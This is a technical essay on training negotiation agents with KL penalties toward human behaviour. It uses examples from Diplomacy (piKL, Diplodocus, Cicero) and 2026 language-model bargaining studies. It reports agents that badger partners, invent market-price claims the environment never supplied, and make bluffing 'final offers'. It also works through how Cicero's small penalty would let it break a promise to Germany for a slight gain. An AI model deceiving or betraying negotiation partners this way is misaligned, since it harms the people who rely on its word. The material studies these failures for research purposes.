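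A negotiation agent can learn the consequences of breaking a promise through self-play only if its simulated partners react as people would. If they forgive too quickly, the value network will overestimate the value of betrayal, and a low λ will let the agent act on that estimate. If they retaliate more harshly than people do, the agent may keep its promises more often than people, even if its objective includes no penalty for dishonesty.

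## Anchoring the training of dialogue and language models

A planner such as piKL applies the KL penalty each time it chooses a move. Many agents that negotiate in words have no planner and send whatever their network writes, so training has to keep them close to human behavior. Developers can do this in several ways, each of which constrains a different part of the agent's behavior.

| Method | What it holds near the data or reference | What it leaves to reward |
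|---|---|---|
| Starting from a supervised model | Behavior before the first reward update | Everything afterwards |
| Mixing supervised and reward updates | The agent's readiness to do what people did | Tactics that people never used |
| Human wording with a learned strategy | Individual sentences | Offers, concessions and persistence |
| Offline learning from recorded dialogues | The range of tactics | How often the agent uses each one |
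| Per-token KL penalty | Total departure from a reference model | Any change that earns more than its penalty |

Starting from a supervised model is the weakest of these anchors. It doesn't pull the agent back toward human behavior once the reward updates begin, so how far the agent drifts depends on the number and size of those updates.

### Human wording with a learned strategy

In 2018, reward training often ruined an agent's language, so He and colleagues separated what the agent offers from how it phrases the offer. In their system, a parser uses hand-written rules to reduce each incoming message to a coarse dialogue act, and a manager, a small neural network, chooses the next act. A generator then finds a message that a person wrote in a similar context and fills in the new price. Only the manager learns from reward, so training can change the offers without damaging the sentences.

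The researchers compared this system with networks that write word by word. They trained both kinds on human dialogues, then trained copies to increase their utility against a fixed supervised partner, with no further supervised updates. Online workers chatted with the agents about CraigslistBargain items and rated each agent from 1 to 5 on how far it showed reasonable human behavior.

| Agent | Human-likeness | Utility per deal | Deals | Utility counting failures |
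|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | −0.15 |
| Supervised, words | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | −0.49 |
| Supervised, acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | −0.11 |
| Supervised, acts with pricing rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | −0.08 |
| Reward-trained, words | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | −0.38 |
| Reward-trained, acts | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | −0.56 |

The reported utilities must be averages over completed deals only, because an agent that fails most of the time could not otherwise average 1.00. The last column is calculated from the previous two, counting each failure as −1, as in training.

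The reward-trained word model's three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote, and it almost always offered to pick the item up and then named its target price. The act-based agent sounded much more human, but it had learned to insist on its offer. It reached a deal in only 22% of conversations and performed worst of all when failures were counted.

A conversation about a fitness tracker shows how an agent can write human-sounding sentences but bargain in a way people wouldn't. The agent, trained to prolong conversations, asked a seller to take $36 for the $60 tracker. After the seller refused, it proposed $36 twice more in different words. The seller said $50 was the minimum, and the agent still entered a formal offer of $36.

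On the Deal or No Deal task, reward training lowered the act-based agent's average score from 5.2 to 3.3 points and its deal rate from 67% to 38%. He et al. attribute the drop to the partner used in training, which gave in if the agent insisted for a few turns.

Simple rules about offers worked better. In one version, the supervised manager chose the type of act, and a rule set any counteroffer halfway between the two sides' current prices. This agent had the highest human-likeness rating of any program in the table and, by a small margin, the best utility when failures were counted. The rule directly constrained concessions, while the human wording did not.

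### Mixing supervised and reward updates

Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, compared four ways of training an agent to play Deal or No Deal. The agents exchanged only coarse acts (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end), so their wording was not a factor. The researchers deliberately started every agent from a limited set of human dialogues that had little variety and often ended in quick agreement.

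One agent learned only from these dialogues. Another then trained for reward against a fixed supervised partner. A third also trained for reward, but with supervised updates at regular intervals.

The fourth method, targeted data acquisition, improved the practice partner instead. The researchers selected the 500 negotiations in which the partner's model assigned the lowest probability to the agent's acts. An expert model then took over the partner's side of those negotiations, and the researchers retrained the partner on the results. If the agent badgered its partner, for example, the expert's responses could teach the partner to refuse. The expert was a supervised model trained on the full human dataset as a stand-in for human annotators.

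The next table gives the results of negotiations with the expert model, over 20 training runs. "Advantage" is the agent's score minus its partner's. A deal is Pareto-optimal if neither side could gain without the other losing.

| Training | Advantage | Agreement and Pareto-optimality | Highest possible joint score | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | Low | High | 7% | 8% |
| Mixed | Low | High | 6% | 7% |
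| Targeted | High | Above reward-only | 4% | 5% |
| Reward only | Highest | Lowest | 3% | 4% |

Advantage is an imperfect measure of the agent's own payoff. An agent that scores 6 against 2 has a larger advantage than one that scores 8 against 7.

In one negotiation with the expert, the reward-only agent kept proposing that it take every item, while the expert kept asking for the book and two of the three hats. Both ended with zero points. With the same items and values, the targeted agent got 9 points and left the expert 2. The mixed agent got 7 and left the expert 6, the highest combined score available. Kwon and colleagues illustrate this badgering with transcripts but don't report how often it happened, so there is no rate to compare with people's.

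Mixing in supervised updates stopped the agent from drifting into badgering but also made it give in too easily, because the updates kept it close to human data in which people agreed too readily. In one conversation with a person, this agent first asked for two books and the ball, worth all 10 of its points, then agreed when the person proposed to take everything.

The researchers also varied the frequency of supervised updates, from every negotiation to about every 4,000 negotiations. The results mostly fell between those of the supervised and reward-only agents, so the frequency works somewhat like the anchor strength λ. None of the schedules matched the targeted agent's balance of advantage and Pareto-optimality. When the reward included a bonus for Pareto-optimal deals, the agents agreed more often, but a smaller share of their deals were Pareto-optimal.

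When 101 online participants negotiated with the agents, the rankings were similar, although the participants outscored every agent on average, including the expert. They rated the targeted and mixed agents the fairest and most effective, and were most willing to have those two represent them.

Both experiments used small networks and are now dated. Today's language models usually write fluently without borrowing sentences from people, but a modern agent can still stop bargaining like a person even when its language stays fluent.

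### Learning from recorded dialogues

A developer can also use reward without having the agent practice, by training it on recorded human dialogues and their outcomes to favor what worked. The simplest version of this offline learning is weighted cloning, in which the agent learns to imitate each dialogue with a weight of exp(score/λ), so that higher-scoring dialogues count for more.

If each tactic always earned the same score, this would produce exactly the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. The agent could not adopt a tactic that nobody in the records used, and it would learn from the reactions of real people, including those who left without a deal.

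When a tactic's score varies, though, the weighting favors gambles. Suppose an honest offer always earns 5 points, while an ultimatum earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. Both average 5. With λ = 1, the honest offer gets a weight of e⁵, or about 148, while the ultimatum's weights average about 11,000. The clone's ratio of ultimatums to honest offers would then be about 74 times the human ratio. A developer can avoid this by first estimating each tactic's average score and computing the weight from that average.

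Rare tactics are hard to estimate, however. If people made threats in 0.1% of the 5,808 Deal or No Deal dialogues, the estimate would be based on about six conversations.

### A KL penalty on every token

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its divergence from a reference model over a whole conversation is a sum over the tokens it writes:

D(π ‖ τ) = E[Σ ln(π(yₖ | hₖ) / τ(yₖ | hₖ))],

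where yₖ is the k-th token, hₖ is everything that came before it, and E is the average over conversations the agent takes part in. A token adds to the sum when the agent is more likely to write it than the reference model is, and subtracts when it is less likely.

Developers commonly apply this penalty with one of two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well a conversation will turn out. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic and instead compares several attempts at the same negotiation. Developers usually subtract λ times each token's log ratio from the reward when they use PPO, and usually add the penalty to the training loss when they use GRPO.

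Both algorithms also limit how far each update can move the policy from its previous version. After a few hundred small updates, the agent can still end up far from where it began, so this limit can't replace an anchor.

The offers can change a lot even when the divergence per token is low. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the buyer that claimed it could go no higher than $30 had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. It opened at $10. The reward was the share of the $32.76 gap between budget and cost that the buyer kept, so each dollar off the price was worth about 0.03.

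Suppose a reference model would open at $10 in 5% of such negotiations, while the agent always does. The agent's opening message is 40 tokens long and follows the reference model exactly except for the price. The price token contributes ln 20, or 3.0 nats, to the KL divergence and the other 39 tokens contribute nothing, so the average is only 0.075 nats per token.

With λ = 0.04, the penalty for this opening is 0.12, equivalent to about $4 on the final price. The agent gains overall if the low opening saves it more than that. In the actual experiment, the untrained model offered its full $56 by its second turn, and the trained model paid $30.

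Another agent could make exactly the reference model's offers but phrase them more politely, and also average 0.075 nats per token. The divergence would be the same for both agents. To tell them apart, a developer can split it into two parts:

D(conversation) = D(offers) + E[D(wording, given the offers)].

The low opener's 3.0 nats come entirely from its offers, and the polite agent's come entirely from its language. Training could use a large λ for the offers and a small one to keep the language fluent. Many recent agents already write each offer in a structured field beside the message, which makes the offers easy to track separately.

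### Three training recipes from 2026

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* trains a buyer with GRPO. Tabacof and Joglekar also use GRPO, for sellers of four sizes who bargain over contracts with seven to ten terms. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO in a recipe called SocialRL, which covers six kinds of negotiation and scheduling. All three start with instruction-tuned models, which are already trained to follow requests and be helpful.

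| Recipe | Starting model | KL coefficient | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 0 | None needed |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Gemma 4, 2.3 to 31 billion | 0.04 | Each seller's starting model |
| Hua and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Not stated in the main text | Not stated in the main text |

None of the main comparisons in these papers varies only the KL penalty. They show how agents bargain after such training, but not how much the penalty changes their tactics or payoffs.

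The buyer with a KL penalty coefficient of zero also had no human negotiations in its training, so only its starting point linked it to human behavior. Its opening offers fell quickly over the first 12 training iterations, and for the next eight, sellers kept walking away. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of its deals.

In the final tests, the trained buyer reached a deal 92% of the time when one was possible and kept 84% of the surplus in those deals, compared with 73% and 24% before training. Its deal rate fell to 75% when the seller was GPT-5.4, which it had never practiced against. GPT-5.4 reached a deal with the same seller 91% of the time when it played the buyer, but its reward was 0.18, compared with 0.41 for the trained buyer. Hard bargaining therefore earned more reward even with failed deals counted, though all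 the sellers were language models.

Tabacof and Joglekar used the same penalty coefficient in every run, but their sellers still changed by very different amounts. Before training, the 12-billion-parameter seller named contract terms in its opening message 2.4% of the time. After 104 steps at the standard learning rate, which sets the size of each update, it did so 36% of the time. At triple that learning rate, it reached 77% after only 56 steps.

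The larger change in behavior did not hurt buyers more. On a scale from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract, this seller gained 0.063 over its untrained version at the standard rate and about 0.076 at the triple rate. In negotiations that both versions closed, the buyer's loss was 88% of the seller's gain at the standard rate and 55% at the triple rate. Combined welfare rose detectably only at the triple rate.

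The penalty did not always preserve the wording either. When the researchers trained the smallest seller at ten times the standard rate, fragments of the structured offer appeared in the text of 92% of its messages, and 53% of the messages began with "I appreciate".

The logged KL figures are easy to misread. The 0.44 for the largest seller at the triple rate is probably an average per token, so the total for a conversation would be many times larger. The share of that seller's openings that named a term had risen from 26.0% to 99.7%, and this change alone implies a divergence of at least 1.3 nats for the opening message, which is more than the logged figure.

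For SocialRL, Hua and colleagues trained a separate agent for each setting. The table covers four of these settings, with utility on a scale from 0 to 1. In CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle salary, holidays and three other terms. "Firm" messages contain commitments such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable".

| Setting | Utility | Firm messages | Polite messages |
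|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | 0.48 → 0.50 | 1% → 11% | 16% → 59% |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.58 → 0.66 | 2% → 2% | 8% → 36% |
| Craigslist | 0.32 → 0.58 | 3% → 23% | 53% → 51% |
| Job Interview | 0.48 → 0.59 | 2% → 43% | 35% → 40% |

(The message counts for Job Interview come from a version that also had supervised training, while its utility comes from one trained on reward alone.)

Commitment language rose sharply in three of the four settings, while politeness rose or barely changed. In the fourth, Deal or No Deal, the agent earned more without using more commitment language. The counts don't show how many of the "final offers" were bluffs.

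The Craigslist buyer also learned to invent market claims. The share of its messages that referred to market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7% to 29.6%, although the environment supplied no such prices, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that some were fabricated. The increase came during a supervised stage before PPO, when the model learned from another model's negotiations. If a developer froze the model after that stage and used it as the reference, the KL penalty would do little to discourage invented claims, because the reference model would already make market claims often.

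### Closeness to an assistant is not closeness to people

In work with large language models, the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model that training started from, and that model can negotiate in very unusual ways. Before training, the SocialRL buyer revealed its private target price in 52.7% of its Craigslist messages and opened below that target in only 3% of games. People do open below their targets, as the buyer of the ten-year-old television did.

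After training, the SocialRL buyer opened below its target in 78% of games. On this one choice, its divergence from the starting model is

0.78 × ln(0.78/0.03) + 0.22 × ln(0.22/0.97) ≈ 2.2 nats.

If people opened below their targets half the time, the same agent would be only 0.17 nats from them. In that case, a strong penalty toward the starting model would suppress an ordinary human tactic and could keep the agent further from human behavior than reward training alone would.

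In the 2026 honesty study, untrained language models often misled partners who knew less than the models did. If a model does this more often than people would, a KL penalty that keeps an agent close to that model allows more deception than a human anchor would.

SocialRL shows how much the reference matters. To combine its specialists into one agent, Hua and colleagues had the new agent write its own messages and trained it to reduce D(agent ‖ specialist) token by token. This is the same divergence as in the KL penalty, but the reference is a trained bargainer instead of the human anchor, so reducing it taught the agent to bargain harder. After 60 steps, the combined agent's average utility had risen from 0.46 to 0.60, close to the specialists' 0.62. On Craigslist, it rose from 0.40 to 0.56.

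To keep a language model close to human negotiators, a developer can instead use a copy trained on human negotiations as the penalty's reference. As with any other clone, the developer would first check the copy's rare tactics.

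## Measuring what the anchor costs in payoff

The KL penalty stops an agent from always taking its best-paying action, so it should lower the agent's score. For a single decision with a partner whose behavior doesn't change, the loss has a simple limit.

Let a\* be the best-paying action and π\* the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty. An agent that always took a\* would score u(a\*) − λ · ln(1/τ(a\*)) after the penalty, and π\* must do at least as well:

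E[u under π\*] − λ · D(π\* ‖ τ) ≥ u(a\*) − λ · ln(1/τ(a\*)).

The divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only increase the left-hand side. Rearranging then gives

u(a\*) − E[u under π\*] ≤ λ · ln(1/τ(a\*)).

In the example with three openings, the threat has the highest payoff, 6.5 points, and people use it 5% of the time. With λ = 0.25, the agent can lose at most 0.25 × ln 20, or about 0.75 points. It averaged 6.32 at that setting, so it lost only 0.18. With λ = 1, the limit rises to 3.0 and the actual loss to 0.98. The anchored agent also never does worse than an exact copy of people, who average 5.23, so it can't lose more than 1.27 points at any λ, which is a cruder limit but a tighter one at λ = 1.

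The loss can be larger when people rarely use the best action. If they threatened once in 1,000 negotiations, the loss at λ = 0.25 could be up to 1.7 points. If they never threatened, the agent wouldn't either, and reducing λ would not recover the lost points. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) acknowledges that its own proposal has this limitation, since a penalty that prevents radically inhuman behavior could also keep an agent from outperforming people.

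For a whole negotiation, τ(a\*) becomes the probability that people would make every choice in the best sequence. If the best plan takes five turns and people would make each choice 20% of the time, the limit at λ = 0.25 is about 2 points.

### How a penalty can raise the score

All of this assumes that the agent knows the payoff of each action. In practice it learns payoffs from simulated partners, and its estimates may be wrong. In the earlier example, threats looked worth 6.5 points because the practice partner gave in too easily, but they average only 4 with real people.

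| λ | Score the agent expects | Score with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Copying people | 5.23 | 5.10 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 5.11 |
| 1 | 5.52 | 5.13 |
| 0.25 | 6.32 | 4.59 |
| Reward only | 6.50 | 4.00 |

The agent with λ = 1 gives up about a point by its own estimates. With real people, it scores 1.13 points more than the agent without a penalty, so the anchor increases the measured payoff. The penalty limits how far the agent can act on its mistaken estimate.

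The penalty is still a crude correction. An agent that knew the true payoffs and had no penalty would bluff every time and earn 6 points. Improving the simulated partners, if the designer can, may help more than finding the best λ.

### piKL against clones and in a mixed pool

Jacob and colleagues compared planners with and without the penalty in their no-press Diplomacy sweep, where one planner played against six copies of the human clone. All the planners drew candidate orders from the same network and scored them with the same value network, but they chose among the candidates differently, so the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the penalty's effect.

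The mild penalty, λ = 0.001, raised the planner's score by about 5% compared with no penalty. With λ = 0.1, the planner played more like a human but scored only 1.4 times as much as the clone.

Six identical opponents make a narrow test, so the researchers also filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents: the clone, five agents from earlier papers, an unpenalized search agent called RMBot, and piKL-Hedge with λ = 0.001. piKL-Hedge averaged 32.9% and RMBot 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the errors are independent, the gap of 1.6 points has a standard error of about 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance. The result is consistent with the penalty having a small benefit or no effect, and it makes a large loss in payoff unlikely in this pool.

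The clone averaged only 7.9%. A designer who set λ so high that the agent just copied the clone would give up about 25 points.

### Diplodocus among agents and people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agents in a population of other programs, with 1,000 games per agent, and then with people. The table gives average scores. The standard errors for the population games are all 1 point.

| Agent | Where human data enters | Agent population | Games with people |
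|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor during training and play | 29% | 26% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor during training and play | 28% | 27% ± 4 |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting networks, and candidate orders during self-play | 20% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Clones as training partners | 18% | 23% ± 4 |
| DNVI | Starting networks | 15% | Not tested |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% ± 3 |

DORA learned entirely by playing itself. BRBot trained as a best response to a clone of human play, with its own λ set to zero and its simulated partners kept as close to the clone as possible. DNVI began self-play with networks trained on human data, and DNVI-NPU also kept the human-data network for proposing orders.

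In the agent population, both versions of Diplodocus scored about ten points higher than BRBot, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But Diplodocus had an advantage in this population, because it was trained to expect similar opponents. Five of the eight agents used the same anchored planning method as Diplodocus, and the other three relied on human clones in some way, so Diplodocus should do well against them.

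The games with people don't have this problem. Sixty-two participants, from beginners to experts, played 200 games, each with six people and one of four agents. Each agent played 50 games. The players were anonymous and knew that one of them was a program, but not which one. They had five minutes per turn, and each game ended at a random point after several game years so nobody could plan around a known last turn. The contractor running the tournament ended too many of the first 80 or so games early, and the researchers corrected the mistake when they found it.

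Diplodocus-High averaged 27%, Diplodocus-Low 26%, BRBot 23% and DORA 13%. Among the 43 people and agents who played at least five games, the two Diplodocus agents ranked first and third by Elo rating, BRBot sixth and DORA thirty-second. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus outperforms the best people, and that these games alone don't clearly show a difference between it and BRBot.

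The four-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot has a standard error of nearly six points, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. Each agent would need to play roughly 400 games instead of 50 for a gap of this size to be twice its standard error. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so the evidence that some human data helped is much stronger.

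These results don't measure how much payoff the agent loses by keeping its own moves near human rates, because after the first turn Diplodocus plays with a λ so low that the penalty hardly restrains it. The benefit must come mainly from the anchored partners in training and the value network that learned from them. Bakhtin and colleagues similarly attribute the lead over BRBot to simulated partners that blunder less than the plain clone and so teach the agent to estimate difficult positions better.

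### Different opponents, different costs

DORA plays very well with copies of itself, and its training method reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy without any human data. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, an agent that has found an equilibrium can't lose on average against any opponent, so it has little need to resemble people. In the seven-player game, where players have to cooperate, DORA scored slightly below an equal share. One expert player who reviewed its games wrote that it failed to account for vindictiveness. It repeatedly played as if Russia would always choose the best move and therefore not attack.

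Two equally well-trained self-play agents can each do poorly among copies of the other because they learned incompatible ways of playing. SearchBot, an older agent that was unchanged between the two tests, averaged 13.4% in the pool that Jacob and colleagues used and 7% in Bakhtin and colleagues' population.

The cooperative card game Hanabi provides a cleaner test of the penalty. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), researchers built stand-ins for human players by training a clone further under a KL penalty, then repeated the training from the same clone with the same settings but no penalty. The unpenalized agents drifted toward strategies that didn't fit the clone's human conventions. The clone averaged only 7.19 points with copies of itself, but 18.92 with two of the anchored stand-ins. It followed human conventions well enough to be a useful partner but made too many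 mistakes to score well with its own copies.

The anchor's effect on payoff depends on who the agent negotiates with. Staying human-like may lose an agent points against copies of itself but gain it points with people.

### How to run the test

To measure how much the anchor lowers a negotiation agent's payoff, a designer should train several copies that differ only in λ, including an unanchored one with λ = 0. The copies should start from the same network, receive the same reward and train for the same number of steps. If the unanchored agent also has a different practice partner, as BRBot does, the test can't separate the effects of the two changes.

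The best test opponents are people like those the agent will meet. Behavioral clones are cheaper, but they can lack the reactions that matter most. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared people with clones in Hanabi. One measure of how players read indirect hints was +61 percentage points for people and about −6 for the clones, with an interval that included zero. The clones were trained on at most 18,300 games and had no further training, so stronger stand-ins may do better. A clone of human negotiators could similarly miss how people respond to a rare ultimatum, which would make an aggressive agent look more profitable than it is.

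The pool of opponents can also change during a test. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) describes Milton, an agent that bargained in a live pool of more than 450 others. Milton ranked 11th on August 28, 4th on August 29 and 96th on August 30, although its bargaining policy hadn't changed and its share of the payoff stayed at 0.49. A rating only compares an agent with the others playing at the time, so a designer should report the payoff itself and run the anchored and unanchored agents over the same period.

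Milton's developers also assigned individual games at random to an old or a new policy. With about 10,600 negotiations under each policy, they measured a gain of 0.071 from a new pricing method, with a margin of less than 0.01 either way. Another change, based on the estimated value of rejecting an offer, made the agent ask for too little and accept offers too readily. The data behind the estimate came from a period when the other agents were becoming tougher. This is the same problem as the mistaken threat payoff, except that here the error made the agent too soft.

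When the opponents are programs, a designer can reduce noise by giving every version of the agent the same negotiations, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did, and comparing two versions' payoffs on each negotiation.

**Own and joint payoff.** An agent's gain may come at its partner's expense or from a better deal for both. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues had one trained model play both sides, with only the buyer knowing the other side's limit, training moved the average price of completed deals toward the seller by 21% of the surplus. With failed deals included, the seller gained 15% and the buyer lost 22%, so together they were 7% worse off. Neither prices alone nor the seller's earnings alone would have shown this joint loss.

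In games where both sides can gain, a useful measure is each payoff divided by the most that an efficient deal could produce. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) uses this measure for a game in which three players trade colored chips, and cites an average of 0.537 for 72 groups of people without AI help, which means they left almost half of the possible gains unclaimed. An agent that copies people too closely may do the same, in which case the anchor would also reduce the payoffs of the agent's partners.

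How a test scores failed deals can reverse its result. Suppose an anchored agent closes 95% of its negotiations and keeps half the surplus on average, while an unanchored one closes 75% and keeps 65%.

| Value of a failed deal | Anchored agent | Unanchored agent | Cost of the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the average | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.475 | 0.488 | 0.01 |
| −0.3 | 0.46 | 0.41 | −0.05 |

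Papers differ in how they score a failed negotiation. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) gives it a reward of zero. Tabacof and Joglekar set its value below that of the worst possible contract, so their sellers are always better off accepting something. *EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains part of its agent on a return that adds 2 for any agreement, whatever its terms, and subtracts 2 for a breakdown. A test should use what the agent's user would actually get without a deal. For someone selling a common item, that may be the next buyer's offer minus the cost of waiting.

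In a single negotiation, a partner can walk away but can't punish the agent by refusing to deal with it again. The price experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues consist of separate negotiations that neither side remembers. The Diplomacy tournament hid everyone's identity, which kept people from ganging up on the program but also from learning whom to trust. Both designs leave out the harm a bad reputation does, so they probably make the unanchored agent look better than it would in a long business relationship.

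*Convex Markov Games* (2024) studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose each round whether to cooperate. The researchers began with a KL penalty toward the policy people had used in experiments, then gradually removed the penalty. Each player's final payoff was 0.48, compared with 0.46 when both followed the human policy. A player facing the human policy could gain as much as 0.47 by switching to the best reply, but a player facing the learned policy could gain almost nothing by deviating from it. In this small game, starting from human play led to a stable policy that was slightly better for both players. The calculation assumes that both sides use the new policy, so it doesn't show how people would respond to it.

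A designer can test this directly by having the same people negotiate several times with the same agent, identified by a name they will recognize. The measurements should include the payoff in each round and how many people choose to continue.

### Price haggling and conversation

The Diplomacy results don't carry over easily to a buyer and seller haggling over a sofa. The games had no messages, so no one could bluff in words or be talked into a worse deal. The total score was also fixed, so the scores couldn't reflect a deal that helps everyone. A badly treated Diplomacy player can join with others against the offender, while a buyer facing a stubborn seller can usually only leave. Cicero did well in a league where players talked, but it wasn't compared with an unanchored version.

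Recent bargaining experiments don't compare payoffs at different penalty strengths. Tabacof and Joglekar kept their KL penalty fixed and ran each combination of model size and learning rate only once. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also kept theirs fixed, and *Learning to Negotiate* drops the penalty, citing earlier findings that it can restrict exploration.

Hua and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much payoff a penalty could take away. A very strong penalty toward their untrained model would leave it almost unchanged, so the loss would be about equal to the gain from training. This gain was small in CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal but much larger on Craigslist. In Marketplace, another price negotiation, utility rose from 0.17 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The potential loss was therefore largest in price haggling, at least when the reference was an assistant that bargained badly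 and the partners were simulated. People bargain better than that assistant in some ways, so a human anchor would probably reduce payoff less.

One experiment varies the penalty in conversation, though in counseling rather than negotiation. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) trained language models for motivational interviewing, in which a counselor helps a client find their own reasons to change. The researchers scored the trained model's replies against the original model's on two measures, where 0.5 means the two models did equally well. With penalty strengths of 0.5 and 0.3, the trained model scored 0.38 for keeping to the goal of the session and 0.61 for being attuned to the client. At 0.05, the first score fell to 0.26 and the second rose to 0.73. Because weakening the penalty lowered one score and raised the other, their average stayed at about 0.49 and would have hidden the change.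 These figures come from a single training seed. A negotiation test that reported only the agent's own payoff could hide a similar trade-off.

Researchers already have people bargain with language models, so a direct test is feasible. In *PieArena*, students negotiated with language models through a web interface, as a class exercise and as a final assignment. They completed 89 sessions in one study and 55 in the other, and about 92% of the sessions in each study ended in a deal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) recruited 216 people and gave them a reason to bargain seriously by paying them a bonus equal to what they gained in one of their two games, but people and models never played each other.

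A test of the anchor would need more sessions than that. It would take about 175 negotiations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the deal rate from 92% to 82%. Testing four agents, one with λ = 0 and three with different penalty strengths, would take about 700 negotiations, and more if the differences in payoff are small.

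## Checking for deception and aggression: Cicero and Diplodocus

To learn whether an anchored agent deceives or bullies people, researchers have to compare what it writes with what it plans and what it then does, because a high score doesn't show how the agent earned it. Cicero is unusually well suited to this comparison because it plans with a human anchor, talks freely with people, and bases each message on an explicit set of planned moves that researchers can record. Diplodocus sends no messages, so researchers can only use it to study whom an anchored agent attacks and whom it helps.

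### One turn of Cicero

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate Cicero's planning with a position in which it plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. Cicero asks England whether they should call off the fight. England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic.

Cicero first updates its anchor. A model trained to imitate human play takes in the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations, and predicts the orders of all seven players. England's friendly reply makes an English retreat more probable under this model. For each player, the planner then collects candidate orders from the anchor and from a network trained by self-play, and keeps the 35 that are most probable under the anchor.

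Next, Cicero predicts what each other player will do. Conversations in Diplomacy are private, so Germany doesn't know what Cicero and England have agreed. Cicero therefore runs DiL-piKL, the planner with a range of λ values, separately for itself and each other player. For England, it simulates 256 rounds in which only Cicero and England adjust their policies, while the self-play network supplies the other five players' orders. The λ values run from 0.001 to 0.3 before an adjustment for how uncertain the position is. The simulated England may stick closely to what people would do after this conversation or, at low λ, break its word for a small gain.

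In the example, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat. If England had instead replied that it couldn't trust Cicero, Cicero would have predicted about a 90% chance of an attack.

Cicero then combines its six predictions and chooses its own orders, a, to maximize

u(a) + 0.003 · ln τ(a),

where u(a) is its expected final score, from 0 to 1, and τ(a) is the anchor's probability for those orders given the conversation. Here it moves its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. In another version of the example, England also asks Cicero to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero still withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

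The intent for Cicero's next message combines the orders it has chosen for itself with a set of orders for the recipient. Cicero picks the recipient orders that would help it most, from those that the recipient is reasonably likely to make and that a person might plausibly bring up at this point. The dialogue model writes messages to fit the intent, and several filters reject the bad ones. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan when the turn ends.

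### What a weight of 0.003 allows

Cicero always plays the orders with the highest total instead of sampling from a policy. An agent that always chooses action a has a KL divergence of ln[1/τ(a)] from the anchor τ, so the formula is the usual reward minus a KL penalty, with λ = 0.003. The table shows how much higher a move's expected score must be for Cicero to choose it over a more common alternative.

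| How much less likely people are to make the move | Expected score it must add |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.002 |
| 10 times | 0.007 |
| 100 times | 0.014 |
| 1,000 times | 0.021 |

An equal share of the total score is about 0.143, so Cicero's penalty for a move that people are ten times less likely to make is about 5% of an equal share.

Suppose Cicero has promised to support Germany. The anchor assigns a probability of 90% to keeping the promise and 9% to attacking Germany. The planner's expected final score is 0.200 if Cicero keeps the promise and 0.210 if it attacks. After the penalty, these become 0.1997 and 0.2028, so Cicero would attack every time in a position where people would attack 9% of the time. Even an agent that sampled between the two moves using the exact solution's probabilities would attack about 74% of the time.

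A single supply center can be worth much more than 0.01. In a game where the players hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers, if the player with 5 takes a center from the player with 6 on the last turn, its score rises from 10.5% to 15.1%. At λ = 0.003, that gain outweighs the penalty even for a move that people are a million times less likely to make, provided the move is among the 35 candidates.

Earlier in the game, the victim's revenge should make a stab less attractive. But the value network behind u(a) takes only the board and recent orders as input, so it can learn that players strike back after an attack, but not that they strike back harder when the attacker had promised to help them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero doesn't model how its messages affect its relationships over a game.

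### Where Cicero's honesty comes from

Cicero's most important honesty control is that the intent behind each message is its real plan for the current turn. The developers say this maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate. They could instead have let the planner choose whatever intent would produce the most profitable message, even a false intent.

This has two limits. An intent also includes moves for later turns, and those come from a model of what people would say they plan to do, because planning them properly would take too long. If Cicero writes "I'll help you take Munich next year", the promise comes from what a person might say, not from the planner. The intent also describes Cicero's plan only at the time it writes the message. If Cicero changes its plan two minutes later, the earlier message stays in the conversation, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe no step that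 makes Cicero retract it.

The dialogue model also sometimes contradicts its intent, so the developers added a filter. The filter uses a model that predicts orders from conversations to estimate the probability of Cicero's planned orders before and after a candidate message. If the message lowers this probability by more than 0.005, Cicero doesn't send it. The filter should therefore block a promise to stay out of Burgundy when Cicero plans to move there.

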